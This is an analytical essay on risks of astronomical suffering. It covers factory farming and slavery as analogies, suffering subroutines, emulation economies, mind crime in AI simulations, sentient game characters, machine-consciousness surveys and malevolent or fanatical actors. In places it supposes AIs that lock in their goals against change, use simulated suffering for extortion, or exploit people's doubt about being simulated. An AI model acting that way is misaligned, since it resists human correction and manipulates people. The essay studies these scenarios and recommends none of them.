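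The number of these animals in factory farms is harder to estimate. In *Global Farmed & Factory Farmed Animals Estimates*, Anthis and Reese Anthis (2019) estimated that 74% of farmed land animals and virtually all farmed fish live in factory farms, but warned of substantial uncertainty. Our World in Data estimates that 99% of US livestock, or just over 10 billion animals, were in factory farms in 2022.

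West (2017) points out in *An Argument for Why the Future May Be Good* that farmers once had to let chickens outside at least some of the time to prevent vitamin D deficiency. Synthetic vitamins allowed farmers to keep the birds indoors for life. Antibiotics then allowed them to pack the birds together, with about 67 square inches each, or roughly two-thirds of a sheet of paper. Each invention raised *c* by making the method with more suffering cheaper, even if farmers became no crueller.

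Slavery is the second model. Sotala and Gloor note that advances in seafaring made possible the transatlantic slave trade, in which traders shipped close to 12 million Africans into slavery. The planters wanted cheap labour. Unlike chickens, enslaved people could describe their suffering, and many did, so ignorance explains little of it. Buyers and owners knew about the suffering, but *w* was still too low.

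Most societies eventually came to reject slavery. DiGiovanni worries that a future society might be unable to do the same if an AI locked in values that permit such treatment. An AI judges any plan to change its goals by the goals it has now, so it has a strong incentive to keep them.

Both examples show that people can tolerate cheap methods with terrible side effects for a long time. They are weaker evidence about digital labour, because chickens and humans could already suffer before anybody put them to work. Someone who builds a digital worker chooses its design, so the argument is incomplete without a reason why the cheapest design would produce a worker that suffers.

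### Why an AI might build workers that suffer

Suffering subroutines are the usual candidates for incidental suffering. Tomasik explains on the website Reducing Suffering that they are typically parts of a system that are too simple to speak up for themselves. The argument for expecting an AI to create them starts from the function of pain in animals.

A child who touches a hot stove pulls away at once, but this reflex only limits a single burn. The neuroscientist Seymour, in *Pain*, argues that the main benefit lies in all the later occasions when the child does not touch a stove. Learning this can be difficult. If five actions in a row end in a burn, the learner has to work out which one was the mistake. Engineers call this the credit assignment problem. Reinforcement learning, a family of methods by which a program learns from rewards and penalties, solves it by passing the warning backwards.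 The learner keeps a value *V* for each situation, which is its estimate of what is still to come. After each step it computes an error,

*δ* = *r* + *V*(next) − *V*(now),

where *r* is any reward or pain that arrives on the way, and it then corrects *V*(now) by some fraction of the error.

Suppose all values start at zero, the burn counts as −10, and the learner corrects the whole error each time. The first burn lowers the value of the fifth situation to −10. On the second run, arriving in the fifth situation is worse than the learner expected, so the value of the fourth drops to −10 too. By the end of the fifth run, the value of the first situation has also dropped to −10, and on the next run the learner can turn back before it gets burned.

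Seymour reviews evidence that brains learn from pain in a similar way. Conversely, Petrowski and Gašić (2026) gave reinforcement-learning agents in simple grid worlds a learning signal inspired by biological pain, and compared models of normal and chronic pain. Whether such a program could feel anything is a separate question.

A superintelligence might need robots to mine and build, and programs to do its research. These workers would have to avoid damage and learn from mistakes, as animals do. Sotala and Gloor reason that pain might be the simplest way to achieve this, since evolution produced it, and that a superintelligence might use it for the same reason. It might also lack anything like the empathy that restrains people. Humans evolved empathy while living among others whose cooperation they needed, which a superintelligence with no rivals would not need. Tomasik writes that the pursuit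 of profit and power may outweigh compassion.

The inference from evolution is weak, as Gloor acknowledges. Evolution could only modify the nervous systems that animals already had, while an AI could design its workers from scratch. Evolution's use of pain therefore does not show that pain would be the most efficient option for an engineer. Gloor is also unsure whether workers would perform at their best if they occasionally suffered.

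If they did suffer, they might have no good experiences to set against the bad ones. Sotala and Gloor base this possibility on the psychologist Barbara Fredrickson's theory that negative and positive emotions have different functions. Negative emotions prompt fairly specific responses. Fear makes people want to escape, for example, and disgust makes them want to get rid of something. Positive emotions prompt a much wider range of behaviour, which brings benefits later. Joy makes people playful, for instance, and play builds strength, skills and friendships.

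A superintelligence running a command economy could benefit from workers with fixed responses to danger and failure. It would benefit less from workers that built up their own strength and friendships, because it could supply whatever they needed and would want to stay in control. This could produce a huge population of workers that feel fear and disgust but hardly any joy.

*Going beyond psychopathology*, an article on positive emotions and resilience, counts interest among the positive emotions, and interest leads people to explore and take in new information. Sotala and Gloor accept that a superintelligence would value its workers' intellectual resources where these helped with the job. A robot scientist might therefore need something like curiosity, while a robot that welds the same joint all day might not.

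### Gloor's three routes

Sotala and Gloor give three routes to suffering subroutines on a large scale, all from Gloor's earlier work. One is an AI whose goals cover only the welfare of humans, or of minds sufficiently like theirs. It would look after every human but disregard any suffering in its worker programs, because nobody had specified that those programs might matter. This could happen even if its makers gave it exactly the goals they intended.

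Incidental suffering could also come from an AI that places no value on avoiding anyone's suffering because the attempt to give it human values failed. Gloor adds that some of these indifferent AIs would probably be worse than others. A paperclip maximiser always wants more paperclips, and anything it spends on research or security leaves it fewer resources for making them. An AI that only wanted to protect one paperclip, or to keep its own reward signal at the maximum, would give up almost nothing by spending a galaxy's resources on precautions. Gloor suspects that the AI with the modest goal might therefore run more of the computations that could contain suffering.

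The remaining route starts from a goal opposed to suffering. A classical utilitarian AI would prefer workers that feel no pain, other things being equal, but developing them might take time. Sotala and Gloor cite Bostrom's estimate that every second of delay in colonising space loses 10^14 potential lives, or about 3 × 10^21 a year. Suppose the AI could either launch its colonising machines now, with 10^18 suffering workers on board, or spend a year designing painless ones. Even if it counted each worker's misery as a thousand times worse than the loss of one potential life, launching now would be as bad as losing 10^21 lives, about a third of the loss from waiting, so it would launch now.

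Gloor calls this AI "uncooperative" because it gives no weight to people with other values, some of whom would gladly wait a year. Making an AI pursue the goals its designers intended would prevent only the suffering that comes from indifference, since the other two AIs might be doing just what their designers asked.

### Workers in a competitive economy

Incidental suffering can arise without a superintelligence in charge. Bostrom (2014), in *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, an excerpt from the book *Superintelligence*, imagines a lightly regulated economy in which emulations of human brains do the work and the owners of capital compete for profit. Bostrom thinks the emulations' happiness would depend on which mood made them most productive, because their owners could adjust their moods directly, with the digital equivalent of drugs or brain surgery. He therefore thinks we can infer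 little about their happiness from worldwide surveys, in which people rate their own happiness at 3.1 on average on a scale from 1 to 4.

Nobody knows which mood makes workers most productive. Bostrom suggests that cheerfulness may have evolved partly because it made people popular, by signalling that they were healthy and doing well. If so, humans may be more cheerful than is best for productivity, and employers might prefer workers with an anxious fixation on avoiding mistakes. Bostrom describes a worker running on a steep treadmill, with its next break 49 years away, when it will die. But the best mood for most jobs could equally be "joyful eagerness", and virtual palaces and beaches would cost little to provide. Bostrom predicts neither outcome.

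The economist Robin Hanson is more optimistic about emulations. *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994) describes a future in which emulations copy themselves quickly and wages fall, but total wealth rises and evolution favours emulations that value life even when it is hard or short. Sotala and Gloor say that in Hanson's later work, emulations work most of the time but are generally happy. They object that this depends on economic pressure and well-being happening to coincide, and that Hanson gives no reason to expect a happy future if they don't.

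A being can also value its life without enjoying it. Sotala and Gloor discuss a study in which people in slums reported being more satisfied with their lives than outsiders might expect. They caution that it mainly measured life satisfaction, which is separate from how often people feel bad. Evolution could likewise produce emulations that desperately want to go on living but are miserable most of the time.

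Kind employers might not be able to fix this on their own. If a firm that treats its emulations well falls one per cent further behind an otherwise identical rival every year, it will be less than a hundredth of the rival's size after 500 years. Sotala and Gloor similarly argue that, in an arms race, nearly everyone would be better off if every country halved its military and spent the savings on infrastructure, but that no country has an incentive to go first. Competition can therefore have the same effect as indifference even where *w* is positive, because agents who spend resources to avoid suffering gradually lose control of those resources to agents who don't.

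Daniel's "voiceless" minds, which might be the first sentient AIs that people create, are a different case because the people in charge might willingly pay for an alternative if they knew about the suffering. An emulation could complain, but a subroutine that moves a robot's arm can't, even if it is part of a system that writes fluent prose. The third premise is therefore slightly too narrow, since an agent can also fail to pay for an alternative because it doesn't know that anyone is suffering.

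### Side effect or means

Under the two-question test, a worker's pain is a means if the worker's maker relies on the suffering, and a side effect if a worker that felt nothing would serve the maker just as well. The test is hard to apply to workers that learn through pain, because "pain" has two meanings.

"Pain" can mean either the signal that corrects the learner's values or the conscious feeling. Seymour asks whether the brain's teaching signal is the pain that people consciously perceive or a separate, subconscious process. If they are separate, an AI worker with only the signal would avoid damage just as well as one that also felt pain, so the suffering would be a side effect. If the feeling is the signal at work, no one could remove the feeling and keep the signal.

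Even then, most cases look incidental, because whether suffering is intended depends on what the agent selects for. An AI that tests a million designs and keeps the one with the fewest errors is selecting for accuracy, and may have no concept of suffering. An employer who makes emulations more anxious because anxious workers are careful relies on the anxiety itself, so the suffering is agential. The emulation economy could contain both kinds. The difference matters less for prevention here than with sadists, because both the AI and the employer would switch to a painless worker that did the job better at lower cost.

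### "Not evil, just lazy"

West argues that such workers will eventually exist. West had expected the future to be bad until an anonymous acquaintance offered a different reading of factory farming: people are generally "not evil, just lazy", so they cause suffering only where it saves them effort. The most efficient solutions don't seem to involve suffering, and technology keeps moving towards efficient solutions. Cars and trucks replaced horses and mules. Industrial machinery meant that much of the United States no longer needed slavery to create wealth, and cultured meat may do the same for animal farming. In the terms used above, *c* falls until it is negative.

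The argument also assumes that *w* is slightly above zero. Some people are vegan, and more people pay extra for animal products they believe are less cruel. West knows of no large group that seeks out crueller ones.

West's own history of chicken farming complicates the argument that greater efficiency reduces suffering. Engines helped horses, but vitamins and antibiotics made chicken farming more efficient and increased the birds' suffering. The argument therefore has to be about technology's long-run effects, and rising slaughter figures neither confirm nor refute it as long as cultured meat remains a marginal product.

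Several readers replied that nobody can predict what the lazy solutions of the future will look like. Someone who wants a realistic fantasy game might find it easiest to simulate a world with conscious characters. With enough computing power, a tiny fraction of players could cause an astronomical amount of suffering. Other readers mentioned the problem of motivating digital minds and the possibility that learning involves suffering. West would be surprised if learning required suffering, but agreed that if it did, the claim about efficient solutions would be less clear.

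Another reply was that if the share of beings who suffer falls a thousandfold while the population grows a millionfold, total suffering still grows a thousandfold. West's conclusion that the future will be good could still hold, because the number of happy beings would grow even faster, but an s-risk depends on the total amount of suffering.

One reader thought "greedy" was a better word than "lazy", since it took work to rebuild chicken housing to give each bird less space. The difference matters because greedy agents will make an effort for even a tiny saving.

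A friendlier reader argued that West had the order backwards, and that moral concern comes first and leads people to look for efficient alternatives. On this account, cultured meat began with people worried about farmed animals, and changing views did more than industrialisation to end American slavery. Another reader replied that such changes are slow and patchy, with about 30 million people still in slavery in 2017. If moral concern comes first, West's optimism makes more sense for a future that humans control than for one run by an indifferent AI, which would have no reason to look for a painless method.

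Tomasik pointed out in reply to West that solutions which reduce suffering by removing consciousness also remove happiness. In 2019 Tomasik added a rough estimate of at least a 40% chance of a bad future, based on guesses of perhaps an 80% chance that the future will be very alien to human values and a 50% chance that an alien future would be bad on balance. He also acknowledged that the expected value of the future could still be positive by many readers' values, because a future with human-like values might be very good.

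### Minds that learn without suffering

If *c* is small, a little research or a little concern for digital minds could prevent a great deal of suffering. Bostrom suggests that advanced AIs might not need pleasure and pain, because they could act on an explicit utility function (a rule that scores outcomes) instead of the motivational system that humans inherited from other animals. For emulations, which would have that system, he proposes an option to choose death if their lives became permanently worse than not existing, though a suffering subroutine would probably be too simple to use it.

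The philosopher David Pearce proposes instead to keep feelings but move the whole scale upwards, so that minds respond to "gradients of bliss". Reinforcement learning gives this some support. If a learner runs indefinitely and values later rewards somewhat less than earlier ones, adding the same amount to every reward raises the value of all its options equally, so its choices stay the same. For example, a penalty of −10 and a neutral result of 0 can become 0 and +10. This can fail in tasks that end when the work is done, because a learner that receives a positive reward for every step can collect more by taking longer.

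Moving the reward scale also leaves the prediction errors unchanged. A learner that expects +10 and gets 0 has the same negative error, *δ* = −10, as one that expects 0 and gets −10. Moving the scale could therefore abolish suffering if suffering depends on the level of reward, but it would not help if suffering depends on disappointment.

An engineer might also have reasons to keep a separate signal for harm. Seymour describes evidence that brains learn the values of pain and relief in parallel. Pain values approximate the worst outcome that could follow from an action, and relief values approximate the best. Keeping them separate preserves information and makes behaviour safer. A robot that used a single scale for both might break more often. Engineers might therefore benefit from copying the brain's design, although this reasoning does not imply that the separate signal must hurt.

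Nobody knows how much an agent would have to sacrifice for a painless design. DiGiovanni argues that an s-risk from forced digital labour is unlikely by default if it is very easy to make digital workers that suffer little or not at all, but that otherwise some agents may not make the effort. Gloor speculates that a utilitarian AI willing to cooperate with people who prioritise reducing suffering might eliminate most of the suffering it would cause along the way while giving up no more than 15% of the happy simulations it could run. The figure is only an illustration. An AI that cared only about its own output would not give up even 1% of that output to reduce suffering.

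Tomasik is less hopeful about the simplest processes. Some designs probably contain fewer suffering subroutines than others, but if very basic computations can suffer, any large computer will run some that suffer, even if it simulates a paradise. He is undecided about how much such processes matter. If they matter a lot, the total amount of computation in the future may predict suffering better than how humanely a civilisation treats the minds it can talk to.

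## Simulated minds

Besides creating minds to do its work, an AI might simulate people or animals to learn something, and a sufficiently detailed simulation might contain beings that feel what happens to them. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom named this danger "mind crime", meaning harm to sentient minds that exist inside an AI's own computations. He thought this harm would be easy to overlook because people normally assume that events inside a computer matter morally only if they affect something outside it.

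In Bostrom's main example, an AI creates trillions of conscious simulations of humans to learn about psychology and sociology. It exposes them to various stimuli, studies their reactions and destroys them once it has nothing more to learn, much as scientists kill laboratory rats after an experiment. Bostrom wrote that this might be equivalent to genocide, with far more victims than any genocide in history. He held that whether it is wrong to simulate sentient beings depends largely on what their lives are like.

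Mind crime and s-risks only partly overlap. An AI that gave its simulated people pleasant lives and then deleted them painlessly might have done something like mass murder, but it would not have caused severe suffering. In a reference entry on mind crime, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and others extend the term beyond simulations to an AI's conscious subsystems, so under their definition some suffering subroutines are mind crime too.

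Bostrom listed mind crime among the "malignant" failures of AI, those that cause an existential catastrophe and leave no chance to try again. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 12*, a post for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, one reader objected that mind crime does not fit this definition because it would not stop real humans from carrying on with their lives and could easily happen twice. The objection seems right for a civilisation that keeps control of its AI. Mind crime would then be an s-risk but not an x-risk.

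### Reasons to run a simulation

The simplest reason to simulate minds is to predict what people will do. Yudkowsky writes in his entry that if the best predictive model of a human is detailed enough to be a person, an AI that looks for the best model will create people. Even an AI with kind intentions could do this. A reader in the same discussion pointed out that an AI might mistreat simulated people to learn how to treat real ones well. For example, if it tested a thousand economic policies on a simulated city before recommending the best, the simulated residents would also have to live under the 999 worse ones.

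Gloor suggests that a superintelligence could also simulate Darwinian evolution many times on planet-sized computers to learn how common aliens are and what they probably value. Sotala and Gloor connect this with the "Great Filter", Hanson's term for whatever prevents most dead matter from giving rise to a civilisation that spreads through space. An AI that knew how hard each step towards such a civilisation was could better judge whether it would meet competitors.

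Such research could require a great many runs. Suppose that intelligent life evolves on one in a million planets like the early Earth. The relative error in a count of rare events is roughly 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of events, so an AI estimating the rate to within ten per cent would need intelligence to evolve about 100 times, which would take about 100 million runs. If the simulated animals were sentient, each run that produced complex animals could repeat much of the suffering in Earth's evolutionary history. Many runs might never get past microbes, but even if only one in a hundred produced complex animals, the total suffering would be about a million times what has happened on Earth.

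Yudkowsky's entry also describes an AI that simulates alien civilisations because they might be simulating it. Bostrom mentions simulations that make people outside them unsure whether they are inside one. A member of the reading group calculated that if there are 63 billion simulated humans and 7 billion apparently real ones, someone who cannot tell which group they belong to should be 90% confident of being simulated. An AI could use that doubt to influence real people, who might behave differently if they thought it controlled their world.

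### Accuracy and experience

DiGiovanni argues that the simulations most likely to contain sentient beings are also the most useful. Detailed simulations could give more accurate forecasts, which help with complex plans, so many kinds of civilisation would have a reason to run them. More detailed simulations are also more likely to reproduce whatever makes a world's inhabitants sentient. Whoever runs them might leave the suffering in to keep the results accurate or to save effort. A simulated species that never felt hunger or fear might not compete as real animals do, and its evolution would then reveal little about theirs.

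Not every good forecast requires sentient models. A pollster can predict an election quite well without modelling any voter's brain, and a weather forecast does not track individual air molecules. Adding detail takes computing power, and an AI would stop once the extra accuracy no longer justified the extra computation. Mind crime therefore depends on whether a model would become sentient before the AI stopped adding detail. Nobody knows how much detail sentience requires or how much an AI would use. The danger is greater when computing is cheap, and when the question depends on how particular individuals think.

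A forecaster who cared about the simulated beings could stop the simulations earlier. Gloor mentions that an AI could cause less suffering, without giving up much, by running fewer or less detailed simulations of evolution.

### One population in different classes

Simulated minds are a kind of victim rather than a class of risk. The suffering of the same minds could fall into different classes depending on why they were created.

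Suppose a program simulates ten billion people during a famine, and its owner runs enough copies to make the total suffering astronomical. Every copy has the same starting conditions, so each contains the same amount of suffering.

| Purpose of the simulation | If the simulated people felt nothing | Class |
|---|---|---|
| To learn how famines affect politics | The data would be just as good | Incidental |
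| To make a compassionate rival give way | The rival would have no reason to give way | Agential |
| To provide a cruel owner with victims | The owner would not get what he wanted | Agential |

A cruel owner makes simulated minds suffer for its own sake, while someone who threatens to make them suffer uses the suffering as a means to something else. Suffering in simulated replays of evolution is incidental rather than natural, even though the animals die of hunger, disease and predation, because the AI set up the ecosystem.

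A simulation can also move from one class of risk to another while it is running. Suppose an AI simulates a famine to study it, then keeps the simulation running after the study is finished because a rival has offered to pay to have it stopped. The suffering is incidental while it is a by-product of the study, and becomes agential when the AI starts using it for extortion.

An outsider could not tell these cases apart by inspecting the code, but different measures would prevent them. The researcher would switch to a model that feels nothing if it were cheaper and equally accurate. Such a model would be no use to the owner who wants victims, and the blackmailer could use it only by deceiving the rival into believing it could suffer.

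### A galaxy for everyone

In one of Gloor's scenarios, private cruelty reaches an astronomical scale without a cruel government or a cruel AI. The creators of the first superintelligence tell it to give every living person control of a planet or a galaxy, with no rules about what happens there. The AI obeys, but some of the new owners are curious and amused to see others hurt, and some may be psychopaths. Sotala and Gloor think it practically guaranteed that some owners would inflict widespread cruelty.

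If humanity could reach only tens of millions of galaxies, there would be too few for everyone to have one. With 50 million galaxies and 8 billion people, about 160 people would share each galaxy. If a typical galaxy has 100 billion stars, each person would still have more than 600 million stars. Suppose one owner in a million used the energy of one star to run simulated minds and treat them cruelly. At 10^25 minds per star, those 8,000 people would have 8 × 10^28 victims.

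The risk is agential because the owners want the suffering, even though neither the AI nor its creators do. Even if the average owner were kind, the risk would be much the same, because no owner could interfere with another. Laws and neighbours restrain most sadists in ordinary societies, but they would not under this arrangement.

An AI powerful enough to hand out galaxies could presumably enforce a ban on cruelty, but it would have to inspect the owners' computations and decide which ones contained someone who could suffer. Protecting these minds, which have no other defence, would therefore conflict with a strong form of privacy.

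### Games with sentient characters

Baumann treats violent games with sentient characters as an incidental risk. Sotala and Gloor discuss them under "cruelty-enabling technologies", along with sadism and eternal punishment. They imagine huge online games of fantasy warfare in which people play superpowered heroes and the sentient characters exist "only to be hurt for the pleasure of the players".

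They also explain that the numbers could be large because a player of today's games may kill thousands of computer-controlled opponents. If a sizeable part of a civilisation played, the characters could outnumber everybody else many times over. On Earth, this would still fall short of an s-risk. A billion players who each killed a thousand sentient characters a year would cause a trillion deaths a year, about eleven times the number of land animals slaughtered for food in 2024. At the same rate, a population of 10^25 around a single star could kill 10^28 characters a year.

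The two classifications conflict less than they appear to. Sotala and Gloor group outcomes by the technology that makes them possible, regardless of whether anyone wants the suffering. In the same paper, they give sentient game characters as an example of how the desire for efficiency could go wrong, which is very close to Baumann's reasoning.

As with the simulated gladiators, whether the suffering is agential or incidental depends on what the audience wants. Most players of a war game probably want excitement and a convincing opponent, so Baumann's classification of the suffering as incidental is the better default. If a studio used sentient opponents because they were the cheapest convincing ones, their suffering would be a by-product. But if a studio advertised its characters' real pain to people who wanted them to suffer, the suffering would be agential.

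### Whether software can suffer

All these scenarios assume that a program can have bad experiences. Philosophers disagree about whether a program can have experiences at all, mainly because they disagree about what experience requires.

| View | What experience requires | A detailed simulated person on an ordinary computer |
|---|---|---|
| Computational functionalism | The right computation, on any hardware | Conscious, if the simulation performs that computation |
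| Hardware-dependent views | The right physical processes in the machine | Probably not conscious, though brain-like chips might be |
| Biological views | Living tissue, or something very similar | Not conscious |
| Panpsychism | Nothing special, since experience is everywhere in nature | Unclear, because its parts might not form a single mind |
| Anti-realism | There is no such thing as subjective experience as usually conceived | The question needs restating |

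The best-known argument for functionalism is a thought experiment in which surgeons replace a person's neurons one at a time with chips that send the same signals, so the person's behaviour never changes. If experience depended on living tissue, it would have to fade or vanish during the process while the person went on insisting that everything felt normal. Functionalists find that too implausible and conclude that experience depends on how a system is organised rather than what it is made of.

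A defender of the biological view can reply that experience might fade while the reports continue, or that no chip could do everything a neuron does. Even if the neuron-replacement argument succeeds, it applies only to a brain in which a chip has replaced each neuron. A simulation on an ordinary computer is further removed from a biological brain, because its "neurons" are numbers in memory. Critics compare this to a simulated storm, which does not make the computer wet. Functionalists reply that a mind is more like a calculation than a storm, and that simulating a calculation does produce the answer.

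The neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that a system could reproduce the behaviour and computations associated with consciousness without having any experience, as *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, functionalism was the most popular view of consciousness among specialists in the philosophy of mind, but only 36% accepted it or leaned towards it.

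Simulated minds that have experiences would pose an s-risk only if they could also suffer, and a mind might see colours or follow an argument without ever feeling bad. Sotala and Gloor note that if suffering requires something specific, such as a particular kind of self-model, fewer processes will be capable of it. That would reduce the risk from simple subroutines more than the risk from simulated people, because an accurate copy of a human mind would include whatever lets humans suffer.

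### Evidence and forecasts in 2025 and 2026

No accepted test can show whether a machine has experiences. *AI and Consciousness* (2026) argues that the question is scientifically intractable for now, since researchers cannot settle even human cases such as unborn children and patients with disorders of consciousness. It recommends studying why people perceive AI systems as conscious, but considers the objection that an AI's suffering would be just as real if nobody perceived it. Citing the philosopher David Chalmers, it adds that the ethical harm could be enormous if every conversation with an AI created a conscious being and then ended it.

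*Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) tries to make uncertainty about machine consciousness explicit. The model uses experts' judgments of what a system can do to assess the evidence from several perspectives on consciousness. It then combines the results, weighting each perspective by how plausible experts find it. Suppose, for illustration, that a system has a 30% chance of being conscious under one perspective, weighted at 60%, and a 5% chance under another, weighted at 40%. The weighted average is 20%. Swapping the weights would lower it to 15%, without any new fact about the system. Such figures organise expert opinion and make systems easier to compare, but they cannot settle which perspective is right.

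The most detailed forecasts come from *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025), a survey of 67 people conducted in February and March 2025. They included 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, 20 philosophers and other academics, and 7 professional forecasters. Caviola and Saad defined a digital mind as any computer system capable of subjective experience, and asked participants to count only those with at least roughly a human's capacity for welfare.

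The median participant gave a 90% chance that digital minds are possible in principle and a 73% chance that someone will eventually create one. The participants' timelines look similar to those in a larger survey by Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, who asked 582 AI researchers and 838 members of the US public when AI systems would have subjective experience.

| Respondents | Already | Nearer term | By 2100 |
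|---|---|---|---|
| 67 experts | 4.5% by 2025 | 20% by 2030, 40% by 2040 | 65% |
| 582 AI researchers | 1% by 2024 | 25% by 2034 | 70% |
| 838 members of the US public | | 30% by 2034 | 60% |

The comparison is rough, because the larger survey did not explicitly include brain simulations or require a human-like capacity for welfare. The medians also combine groups that disagreed. For 2040, the median estimate was 50.5% among digital-minds researchers and 50% among AI specialists, but 35% among philosophers and other academics and only 15% among forecasters. Seven forecasters are too few to support a firm conclusion, though they perhaps had the least professional stake in the subject. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably overrepresents people who find digital minds plausible or important. Most participants were connected with effective altruism, AI safety or the forum LessWrong,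 where people tend to take the idea seriously.

Experts are much more sceptical about present systems. In the 2020 survey, 82% of philosophers rejected or leaned against the view that current AI was conscious, and about 3% favoured it, but that was before chatbots became widespread. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) cites a newer survey by Passos-Ferreira and Chalmers, mainly about consciousness in infants. Asked which groups have some conscious members, 6% of respondents chose current AI systems and 39% chose future ones. The question had no option for undecided respondents, so the 61% who did not choose future systems did not necessarily think conscious AI was impossible.

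Caviola and Saad's participants gave brain simulations a median 88% chance of being able to have experiences in principle, compared with 70% for machine-learning systems. But they thought machine learning was more likely to produce the first digital mind, giving it a 50% chance and brain simulation 15%, because companies are already building learning systems on a huge scale.

For some questions, participants had to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040. On that assumption, the median forecast was that digital minds would together have the welfare capacity of a billion humans within five years. Participants disagreed about what share of these minds people would create intentionally. One large group expected almost none and another expected almost all, with a median of 37%. Minds created unintentionally fit the incidental class well, since nobody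 would think to protect them. A high share of intentional creation would not imply agential risk, however, because people can intend to create a mind without intending it to suffer.

The median forecast for the digital minds' overall welfare after ten years was slightly positive, on a seven-point scale from strongly negative to strongly positive, though 20% of those who answered expected it to be negative. Optimists thought that designers might build minds to be happy, or that happy minds might be more productive. Pessimists mentioned neglect, monotonous work and painful training. An s-risk could still occur even if overall welfare were positive.

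Even clear expert agreement might not protect those victims. In a study by Ladak and Caviola, participants imagined a future in which all relevant experts were certain that some very human-like AI systems had experiences, but most still doubted that the systems would experience much. A few developers have begun to act without waiting for agreement. By 2025, Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, had started a research programme on the welfare of its models and was publishing welfare assessments.

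### If digital minds are impossible

If no program can ever suffer, the three classes still apply, because they are defined by what causes the suffering and not by what the victims are made of. But many of the best-known incidental and agential scenarios would be ruled out, including suffering subroutines, miserable emulations, mind crime and sentient game characters. Almost all natural scenarios would remain, since their usual victims are animals.

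The possible scale of suffering would also shrink, because the estimate of 10^25 minds per star assumes that the minds run on computers, which need far less matter and energy than living bodies. Cruel owners of galaxies would need living victims, along with habitats and food for them. An incidental s-risk would still be possible without digital minds, though. DiGiovanni cites an estimate that the Milky Way may contain billions of planets that could sustain life. If settlers spread wildlife to a billion of them and it suffered there as it has on Earth, the total would be about a billion times the suffering in Earth's evolutionary history.

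One possibility between these extremes is that only brain-like hardware can support experience. An AI could then run its simulations on ordinary chips without causing suffering. This would make research much safer, because ordinary chips might also be cheaper, but a sadist could still buy brain-like hardware.

False beliefs about whether software can suffer would affect agential and incidental risks differently. If software cannot suffer but people think it can, a blackmailer could still extract concessions by threatening simulated minds that feel nothing. If software can suffer but people think it cannot, threats to harm simulated minds would stop working, and sadists would lose interest in harming them. Most of the suffering would then be incidental, because researchers and game studios would see no reason to limit what they do to simulated minds.

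## Agential risks, where suffering is wanted for its own sake

Cheap painless methods could end much incidental suffering, but an agent that wants others to suffer has no reason to adopt them. In the terms used for incidental risks, such an agent has a negative *w*, because it would give up resources to cause suffering. Few agents want suffering except as leverage in a conflict, so an account of this kind of s-risk must explain where the desire comes from and how an agent that has it could become powerful enough to act on it.

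### Three human motives

In the typology, Baumann describes three motives with long histories: sadism, hatred of other groups, and retributivism, the belief that wrongdoers deserve to suffer whether or not it does any good. Baumann hopes that sadism will stay rare. Retributive feelings are much more common, as DiGiovanni points out, and hostility towards outsiders can strengthen them.

The motives also differ in how many victims they require. A sadist who enjoys watching pain needs only as many victims as he can watch. A retributivist thinks it good that a guilty person suffers even if no one is watching, so the number of victims grows with the number of guilty people. In *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection*, Althaus warns that fanatics may count everyone who rejects their ideology as a wrongdoer, which would include most of humanity.

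One act can serve all three motives. After plotters failed to kill him in 1944, Hitler had some of them hanged with piano wire and their deaths filmed. According to his minister Albert Speer, Hitler loved the film and had it shown repeatedly.

### Malevolent people and power

That story comes from Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, who argue that people with such tendencies are unusually likely to end up in charge. They use the "Dark Tetrad", four well-studied traits: Machiavellianism (manipulating others for one's own ends), narcissism (an inflated sense of one's own importance), psychopathy (callousness and a lack of guilt) and sadism. People who score high on one tend to score high on the others, and low on altruism, humility and honesty. Some psychologists infer that a general "dark factor" underlies all four traits, much as general intelligence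 underlies many separate abilities.

The correlation matters because Machiavellianism and narcissism often come with an obsession with power and fame, and may help people get them, while sadism itself doesn't make anyone better at politics. If sadists tend to have these other traits too, more of them will reach high office than their share of the population would suggest. Suppose that one person in a hundred is malevolent and that malevolent people are five times as likely as others to become heads of government. Then about 10 of the world's 200 or so heads of government would be malevolent, compared with two if they were chosen at random.

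No one knows the true multiplier. Althaus and Baumann say only that people with these traits "might even be overrepresented" among business, military and political leaders. They name many malevolent dictators, including Stalin, Mao and Saddam Hussein, but diagnosing the dead is difficult, and historians may look harder for cruelty in rulers who did great harm than in those who did good. Political instability and extremist ideologies could also explain the atrocities. Althaus and Baumann reply that people with dark traits are more drawn to violent ideologies, and that some rulers in rather autocratic systems, such as Mikhail Gorbachev and Lee Kuan Yew, governed relatively well. These hand-picked cases show that a ruler's character could matter, but they don't measure how much. Althaus and Baumann call the evidence that malevolent leaders worsen wars, corruption and other broad dangers "fairly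 weak".

Another limit is that researchers have mostly studied psychopaths in prison. Inmates tend to be impulsive, and impulsiveness is one of the traits on the standard psychopathy checklist. A cruel person with good self-control, who flatters the right people and never breaks the law, may be far more dangerous and will probably never be diagnosed.

Althaus and Baumann therefore want tests that a clever liar can't cheat, perhaps brain scans that detect pleasure at the sight of pain. Even a good test would wrongly flag many people, because malevolence is rare. If 10 of 1,000 candidates for office were malevolent, a test that caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 5% of the rest would flag 9 malevolent candidates and about 50 harmless ones. Governments could also use such tests to brand their opponents as psychopaths. In *Risks from malevolent actors*, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours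 rates the problem as "sometimes recommended", because it knows of fewer promising opportunities there than in its top priorities.

### Fanaticism and eternal punishment

A later essay, *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, moves the emphasis from rulers' personalities to beliefs. It defines fanaticism by absolute certainty, a division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and a willingness to use any means. As historical evidence, it lists 116 episodes of mass violence since 1800 that each killed more than 100,000 people. The ten worst account for 181 million of the 266 million deaths, and by the essay's assessment fanaticism was a major cause of eight of those ten. The list deliberately excludes accidental famines and the killing of farmed animals, so it cannot show that people who intend harm have caused more suffering than people who don't care. The essay acknowledges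 that deaths are also an imperfect measure of suffering. North Korea, for example, has killed "only" a few hundred thousand people in recent decades, but most of its 26 million inhabitants live in misery.

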